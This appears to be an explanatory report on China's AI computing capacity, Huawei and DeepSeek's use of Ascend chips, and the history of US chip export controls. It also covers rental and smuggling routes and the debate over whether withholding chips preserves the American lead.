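The total computing power of each country is harder to estimate. By March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 690,000 Nvidia H100s, and 600,000 of the weaker 910B. OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. But Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, some smuggled or in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses such computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. Nvidia's chips could easily provide China with more computing power than domestic ones. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that three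 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

China's target for AI computing capacity is modest by American standards. Its industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the ministry is counting 16-bit operations, the target is about 10 million H100-equivalents, less than half of Nvidia's output in 2026 alone.

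### What a shortage limits

Despite the shortage, Chinese companies can still train models of the size they train today. If the chips at Horinger ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, an optimistic assumption given Huawei's software, they could train a model like MiniMax M4 on 30 trillion tokens in four or five days. That training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train xAI's Grok 4 would take them about six months, while Colossus 2 could do the same work in about two weeks.

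A company will rarely attempt a training run that occupies one of the country's largest data centres for six months. The shortage also limits experiments, because the company cannot use those chips for anything else during the run. A laboratory with 14 times the computing power of its rival can test 14 ideas at a given scale while the rival tests one, although the rival can copy whichever idea works once it becomes public.

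Customers feel the shortage most directly. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it warned that it would struggle to serve the model at full volume until the Ascend 950 arrived in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. Fortune (2026) wrote that Chinese developers were raising prices and ending unlimited subscriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic were also raising prices and limiting use, so high demand was part of the cause.

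A shortage has much less effect on the quality of a finished model, which gives practically the same answers on a slow chip as on a fast one. If its weights are open, foreign companies can run the model on their own Nvidia chips, so it can spread abroad without using China's computing power.

### DeepSeek's service on Huawei chips

By December 2026 DeepSeek was serving a substantial share of its V4.1 Flash traffic on Ascend 950 chips. It then published the software it uses to do this, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours of ordinary operation, the average request had about 98,000 tokens of input. The model typically began its answer within 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens a second.

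Those times are impressive but easy to misread, because the chips did not have to process most of the input. An agent sends its whole history again at every step, and DeepSeek stores the results of processing earlier input so that the chips don't have to repeat the work. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input came from this store, which left only about 2,800 new tokens to process per request.

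According to the same article, each chip read new text at 26,000 tokens a second under full load. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and needs about two operations per parameter, so each chip was doing about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 42% of its theoretical 8-bit speed even without counting attention. Evidently, engineers as good as DeepSeek's can make Huawei's software work well for this model.

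The service also seems to make commercial sense. DeepSeek calculated that each chip brought in about 118 yuan ($16) an hour at off-peak prices. If a chip costs $20,000, it would earn back its price in less than two months of full use, though DeepSeek has other costs and its chips are not always fully used.

Training a model demands more of chips than running one does. A company can run many separate copies of a model, each on its own group of chips, so a fault in one group leaves the others working. In training, tens of thousands of chips work on a single model and have to combine their corrections after every step, so one failed chip or slow connection can hold up all the rest. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

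Huawei said that its chips played a part in training V4, but Quartz (2026) noted that their share of the work is unknown. The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle a large training run is still the claim by Meituan, the maker of LongCat 2.0, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

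DeepSeek is nonetheless committing itself to Huawei. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed sources in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The chips would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, as much computing power as Horinger has now, and take up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But DeepSeek has not given up Nvidia, since the software it published also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

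### China's own means of denial

China can also withhold things that the United States needs. Its strongest position is in rare earths, 17 metals of which it refines more than 90% of the world's supply. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each shipment of any of seven of these metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

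In October 2025 Beijing announced much wider controls, adding five more rare earths and some processing equipment and battery materials. For the first time, the controls also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, the same kind of rule Washington has long used for chips. Beijing suspended the October controls for a year that November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force.

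China has also suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States, along with those on germanium and antimony, until 27 January 2027, according to 王 (2026) in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. It still forbids exports to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

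Rare-earth controls would mainly hurt makers of cars and weapons rather than AI companies. China can use that damage to bargain over chip controls, but restricting rare earths would not directly give it more computing power or quickly reduce the computing power of American laboratories. Suspending the controls for short periods lets China keep threatening to impose them during trade talks. If it did impose them, other countries would have a strong reason to pay for their own mines and refineries, and China's leverage would weaken as these opened.

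Beijing can also refuse to let Nvidia profit from the Chinese market, and it has pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when Washington has licensed the sale, and attributes this to the export controls. Epoch AI, however, finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Refusing American chips guarantees Huawei customers and gives developers a reason to improve Huawei's software, but it makes the immediate shortage worse. A Chinese company needs two Ascend 950s to match the 8-bit speed of each H200 it turns down, and Huawei already cannot make enough Ascend 950s.

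## American chip export controls and how they are evaded

Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so Chinese companies still want Nvidia's. American law determines which Nvidia chips they can legally buy or rent, and it has changed at least ten times since October 2022. Some changes closed gaps companies had found, and others allowed trade again that an earlier rule had stopped.

### How an export control works

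An export control forbids sending specified goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items and describes most of them by what they can do. Its entry for AI chips, 3A090, sets performance thresholds. A company selling a chip above them must check where the chip is going, who will receive it and how they will use it, and needs a licence for many destinations.

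BIS also announces how it will review license applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses an application unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve, while under "case-by-case" review it decides without that presumption. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled chips.

American export controls also cover trade outside the United States, which matters because most of Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan. They apply to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology, software or machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can cover chips that no American company designed or made. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using some of Huawei's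 Ascend chips risked breaking American law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to produce them.

Many of the rules apply only if a company has "knowledge" of a forbidden buyer or use. The legal definition includes awareness that such a buyer or use is very probable, and a company can't escape the rules by deliberately not asking.

### The thresholds

The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP:

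TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers used).

Nvidia's H200 can in theory perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stops buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones that each fall below the TPP threshold. Since October 2023 the controls have applied to a data-centre chip if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

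| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | US policy on sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | Licence needed since April 2025, despite low TPP |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 (8-bit) | 20,920 | 6.0 TB/s | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 (8-bit) | 36,000 | 8 TB/s | Presumption of denial |
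| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 (16-bit) | 12,032 | 3.2 TB/s | Chinese product |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | 4 TB/s | Chinese product |

The H20 has an area of about 814 mm², so its density is about 2.9, slightly below the 3.2 threshold. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia deliberately kept the chip below both thresholds, designing it for China after BIS published them. Both Huawei chips have a TPP well above 4,800. A Chinese company can therefore buy a domestic chip with five times the H20's TPP, although the H20's memory is faster than the 910C's.

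### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that revised them a year later, BIS said the controls were meant to restrict exports that would help China modernise its military and expand surveillance. BIS argued that China wanted advanced chips for AI models that could improve weapons, and said BIS had limited the controls to a few cutting-edge technologies to avoid disrupting ordinary trade.

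The 2022 controls applied only to chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing a chip's connections without changing its processor. Its H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold, but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

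In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a performance density test, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also required licences for shipments to many countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever they were. Some businesses had asked for more notice of such changes, but BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

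The new thresholds still measured only arithmetic performance. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, at 4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.4. That made it much better for running models than its TPP suggested. The rules also allowed Chinese companies to buy high-bandwidth memory for their own chips and to rent Nvidia chips located in other countries.

### Memory, chip factories and the AI Diffusion Rule

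On 2 December 2024, BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and added eight entries to its control list, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The new rule was meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules to cover equipment made outside the United States.

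Companies did not have to comply with parts of the rule until 31 December, and by then Chinese companies had stockpiled enough memory to avoid an immediate shortage. BIS had warned about this kind of stockpiling a year earlier.

TSMC's production of parts for Huawei's Ascend chips had exposed another gap in the controls, at the chip factories. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made factories and packaging companies responsible for more of the checking. They must now presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can rebut the presumption, for example because the designer is on an approved list.

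The Biden administration published its most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, the same week. It was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious users while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Earlier rules had depended mainly on who was buying a chip. This one would also have limited how many chips most of the world could have, making it harder to build large data centres abroad for Chinese customers.

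Under the rule, about 18 close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo could have bought almost none. A typical country in between would have been allowed 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with an additional allowance for approved companies. Chip companies and several partner governments objected strongly. In May 2025, shortly before companies were due to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

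The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether that requirement still applied. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the requirement had been in force all along, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

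Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an "18-month enforcement gap" may have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without licences, and that Trump officials disputed whether any gap had existed. The 18-month figure is too high, because little more than a year passed between the announcement and the guidance. Even if the officials are right that the licence requirement never lapsed, the confusion could still have led to unlicensed sales, because a seller that believed it needed no licence would have shipped the chips.

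### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was below the published thresholds. The requirement also applied to other chips with similar memory or connection speeds, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

The government reversed course in July and told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

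In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid the United States 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which Washington had banned from sale to China eight months earlier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS was now explicitly limiting memory speed as well as processing performance. The limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both.

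To get this more lenient review, an exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their chips because of the sale;
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer is not a military or intelligence user and will not give such users remote access;
- the buyer has security measures and checks its own customers;
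- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States.

The limit on shipments is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000, with about six times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger data centre. Testing the chips in an American laboratory also avoids a legal problem with the 25% payment. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge a tariff when chips from Taiwan enter the country for testing, and Trump called the payment a tariff.

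The certifications about buyers are harder to enforce than the technical limits. A laboratory can test a chip before it is exported, but afterwards the exporter relies largely on the Chinese buyer to report who is using it.

The new policy also treated Chinese companies differently depending on where they wanted the chips. An H200 bound for Alibaba in China could get case-by-case review, but one bound for an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. Alibaba could still lawfully rent an H200 in Malaysia from a non-Chinese company.

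### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company that rents a chip abroad sends data to it and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. This option dates back to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

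The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals without redefining them as exports. A company needs a licence to ship a chip abroad, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if the company knows that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which include China and Russia.

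The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. If an operator starts renting significant computing power to a Chinese company, the change of use can count as a transfer, and the operator may need a licence even if it took no part in the original sale.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in one data centre or in several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, or about 333 B200s, at 36,000 TPP each. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 total 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. With 758 of them, the same training run would have taken five months instead of two. Training a model like MiniMax M4 on 758 H200s would take about 15 months.

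The threshold therefore allows small experiments and modest services but makes it impractical to train a frontier model in one permitted rental. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would be useful for running finished models but much less so for training, because training needs closely connected chips.

Apart from the restriction on rentals, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also restores older licence requirements for many other countries, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and formally repeals most of the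 AI Diffusion Rule.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. Otherwise they face future export restrictions. Shipments already in transit get a conditional 30-day grace period. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. BIS will review data centres' applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many it approves.

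The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos for users, on the ground that they pose less of a threat. But the same chips can run these systems and train language models, so an operator would have to know what its customer is running. The rule also seems not to apply to chips that never left the United States, because renting those out involves no export, re-export or foreign transfer.

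Morrison Foerster also says that some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements are contestable. A data-centre operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice could reasonably object if BIS now treated its old contracts as violations.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the announcement by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, said he had never seen such a thing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. McGuire inferred that Commerce, whose bureau must now process the licences and investigate violations, had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish.

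### Purchase, rental and smuggling

Chinese companies can gain access to restricted chips by buying them under licence, renting them abroad or buying smuggled ones. Each route requires a different policy response. Washington can stop licensed sales by refusing licences, and it has now restricted rentals by regulation. Smuggling is already illegal, so another ban would do little without better enforcement.

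Licensed sales have been unreliable for Chinese buyers because the American and Chinese governments keep changing their policies. Nvidia also halted its sales in China in November 2026, which leaves rental and smuggling as the main ways to get more of its chips.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it can be to tell rental from smuggling. Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. BIS had long treated this kind of business as outside its rules, provided the chips stayed in those data centres and Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned, but if Megaspeed sent chips on to China without a licence, it broke the law.

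News reports have raised the possibility that Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The case looks much the same from the outside whether or not Megaspeed diverted chips, because either way a company in Singapore orders large numbers of them and Chinese companies end up using them.

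Smugglers generally use an intermediary outside China, which orders servers for itself, gives false information about where they will go, and resells them, sometimes through several other companies. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some with false labels. Trump announced the same day that he would allow sales of the H200.

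Such cases show that smuggling happens, but they are a poor guide to its scale, because nobody knows what fraction of smuggled shipments the authorities catch. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would have about 1.7 times the computing power that Horinger has today, equal to about 940,000 of the H20s that China could then buy legally. If the true number were close to 10,000, smuggling would hardly matter. The estimate is also two years out of date, and the chips and incentives have changed since.

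### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May 2025 he had said that there was no evidence of diversion. His admission is good evidence that smuggling occurs, because Nvidia has an interest in denying it, but it does little to show how many chips are involved.

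In his written testimony, Huang was more guarded about Nvidia's own part. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so. This does not rule out that some customers diverted chips without Nvidia believing it at the time. The legal standard of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the important question for investigators is what Nvidia's staff had reason to suspect.

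Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, complained of both smuggling and remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He called for the door to be "slammed shut" if advanced chips were going to China. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify sales to China and asked why the government had let him put profit ahead of security. Her complaint was partly about sales that the Trump administration had approved, which enforcement against smugglers would not stop.

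The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Locating chips, and the bills in Congress

Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has created a senior compliance post and a board committee on export controls, and has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. The fleet-monitoring software Nvidia announced in December 2025 was optional for customers, and smugglers would have good reason not to install it.

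A more demanding proposal is to make chips prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go there and back, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem further away.

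The method fails if someone extracts the key, and a smuggler could keep the chip disconnected. But investigators could start by looking for chips that had stopped responding. The method doesn't prevent rental, because a rented chip stays where its owner says it is.

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require some form of location checking on advanced chips and oblige sellers to report suspected diversion. Three other proposals deal with lawful access:

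- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would write control over remote access into the export control law itself.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.
- The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version. BIS adopted a similar condition for the H200 a few weeks later.

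The remote-access rule already does part of what the first of these bills would do. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called the rule "an important step" in his committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A statute would still matter, because an administration can withdraw a rule, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule, or license what the rule restricts. A statute would also give BIS firmer legal ground for regulating rentals, after 17 years in which it officially held that renting out computing power was not an export.

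## Whether withholding chips preserves the American lead

The argument for the American chip controls has four premises:

1. The capability of AI models depends on computing power.
2. China cannot soon replace the chips that the United States withholds.
3. The United States can enforce the rules.
4. The time gained is worth more than the lost sales and the retaliation.

All four have to hold. If China could make equally good chips by next year, for instance, even perfect enforcement would gain little.

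Many of the people who argue about chip controls have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China. Anthropic wants tighter controls. It competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls restrict, and it needs the same scarce chips. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. That goal is easier to reach while Nvidia cannot sell freely in China. Think tanks have less obvious interests, but *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) is by the president of a foundation whose supporters include corporations.

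### Computing power and capability

The most candid evidence for the first premise comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who spoke to potential investors for nearly four hours in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm it (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but institutions that had invested in the company said it was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

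Liang said that larger models were certainly better and that only a lack of computing power kept DeepSeek from building them. He estimated that the largest Chinese models used tens of billions of parameters per token and guessed that the largest model in the world used about 800 billion. He said that even 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) would not be enough for DeepSeek to train a model that size.

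凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the same transcript, adds that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them received in the previous month or two. Liang saw almost no gap in talent between the two countries. He had a reason to stress the chip shortage because he was raising money partly for chips, but founders do not usually tell investors they are well behind their rivals unless they believe it.

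Moonshot seems to have the same problem. Its major releases usually come about six months apart, and it expects this gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the gap depended only on computing power, its doubling would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its computing power abroad. If two of the six months go on work that needs few chips, the other four would have to stretch to ten, so the foreign share would be about 60%.

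The obvious objection is that Chinese companies built all their near-frontier models while the controls were in force, which they should not have been able to do if computing power matters so much.

However, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so a shortage of chips may delay a company without stopping it. Suppose the cost falls by a factor of g each year, and a company has k times less computing power than its rival. If its own supply does not grow, it can match the rival's present model after

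t = ln k / ln g years.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls 13-fold each year, so g = 13. Liang said DeepSeek was working with a twentieth of American computing power, so k = 20 and the delay is about 14 months. Halving the follower's computing power adds ln 2 / ln 13 years, or about three months, to the delay, however much it had at the start.

This is only a rough guide, and Liang gave several lags, from six months to two years. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months, which suggests that following a known path saves even more than the formula implies. Still, the formula shows why the first premise can be true even when China builds good models. Those models refute only the much stronger claim that the controls would stop China from building them at all.

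The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) calls it telling that the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it. That is a fair criticism of people who promised containment. But one should expect a shortage of chips to cause a delay of some months, and that delay could still be valuable.

A further objection is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an academic paper, cites an argument that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress in this way. But efficiency makes chips more useful, so they remain at least as desirable. Liang told investors that lower costs let DeepSeek train larger models. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish many of their methods, which American companies can use on far more chips. The controls would have sped China up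 overall only if scarcity led Chinese engineers to methods they would not otherwise have found, and if those methods were worth more than the missing chips.

### Replacing American chips

Defenders of the controls point to how far Huawei is behind. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, estimates that Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. He credits the controls with much of this gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also treats Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls are working.

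Liang's own figures support them. He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train a model as large as the world's largest. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, also said that leading Chinese laboratories now need clusters of about 200,000 chips, according to 虎嗅网's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). One such cluster would use nearly a fifth of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

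Critics reply that the controls are helping Huawei catch up by giving it a protected market. When Chinese AI companies could easily get Nvidia's chips, Huawei missed out on revenue and the experience of working with demanding customers. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) argues that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a volume of business that subsidies could not have provided.

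DeepSeek's work with Huawei is good evidence for this. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek could not otherwise get, and DeepSeek supplies the models and engineering that make those chips useful. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. Liang said he was buying the Ascend 950 partly to help Huawei improve its software and the tools around it.

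The usual reply is that China wanted its own chips long before the controls of 2022. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that favours strong controls, dates the effort to 2014. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites an industry estimate that the Chinese government has committed well over $150 billion to semiconductors for 2014 to 2030.

This shows that the controls did not create Beijing's ambition, but it does not rebut the point about customers, because Chinese AI companies kept choosing Nvidia even though state money can build factories. Some of the later spending may also be a response to American pressure, since American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* dates the tension over AI chips to 2018.

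Huawei's market share is weak evidence for either side. Xu said Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in China, at least in the sales Huawei can count, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese suppliers will have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. But market share can rise without any increase in output. If Nvidia's sales in China fell from a million chips to none while Huawei's stayed at 500,000, Huawei's share would rise from a third to 100%, but China would get only a third as many new chips.

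According to Xu, Huawei's chip sales now depend on supply rather than promotion. He expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's perhaps later. A company that already sells every chip it makes cannot sell more when a rival leaves. The protected market can still help Huawei pay for new factories and improve its software, but the benefits will take years. The second premise therefore looks safe for the next two or three years and much less safe after that.

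Dropping the controls might not reopen the Chinese market to Nvidia, because Beijing can restrict Nvidia's sales itself to protect Huawei. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 none had received a chip because Beijing objected, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*.

A clearer test will come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips failed.

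### Enforcement

To enforce the export controls, the US government has to know who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, and keep Chinese companies from renting the same computing power elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on these abilities but do not provide them.

The export controls have performed poorly so far, but they were loosely applied, so their record does not show that strict controls would fail. Chinese companies bought H800s, stockpiled foreign memory and rented Nvidia chips abroad while the rules still allowed it. In January 2026 Washington reopened H200 sales while Congress was discussing limits on chip rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this as sending mixed signals.

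But defenders of the controls cannot keep blaming loopholes for every good Chinese model, because then no evidence could count against the policy. Governments have to choose between policies as officials will carry them out, with exporters lobbying for exceptions and presidents changing their minds. So four years of loopholes count against the controls, even if a stricter version would have worked.

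The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that export controls will preserve the American lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2023 Hoover Institution study, which summarised historical research and found no "substantial evidence" that Western export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. But advanced AI chips should be easier to control than most Cold War goods because so few companies can make them.

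Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. This does not necessarily contradict FDD, which holds that good controls "need not be perfect to be powerful". Prices in China lend some support to FDD's view. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips now costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. Such a server normally holds eight chips, which would together cost about $320,000 at the price Epoch AI assumes.

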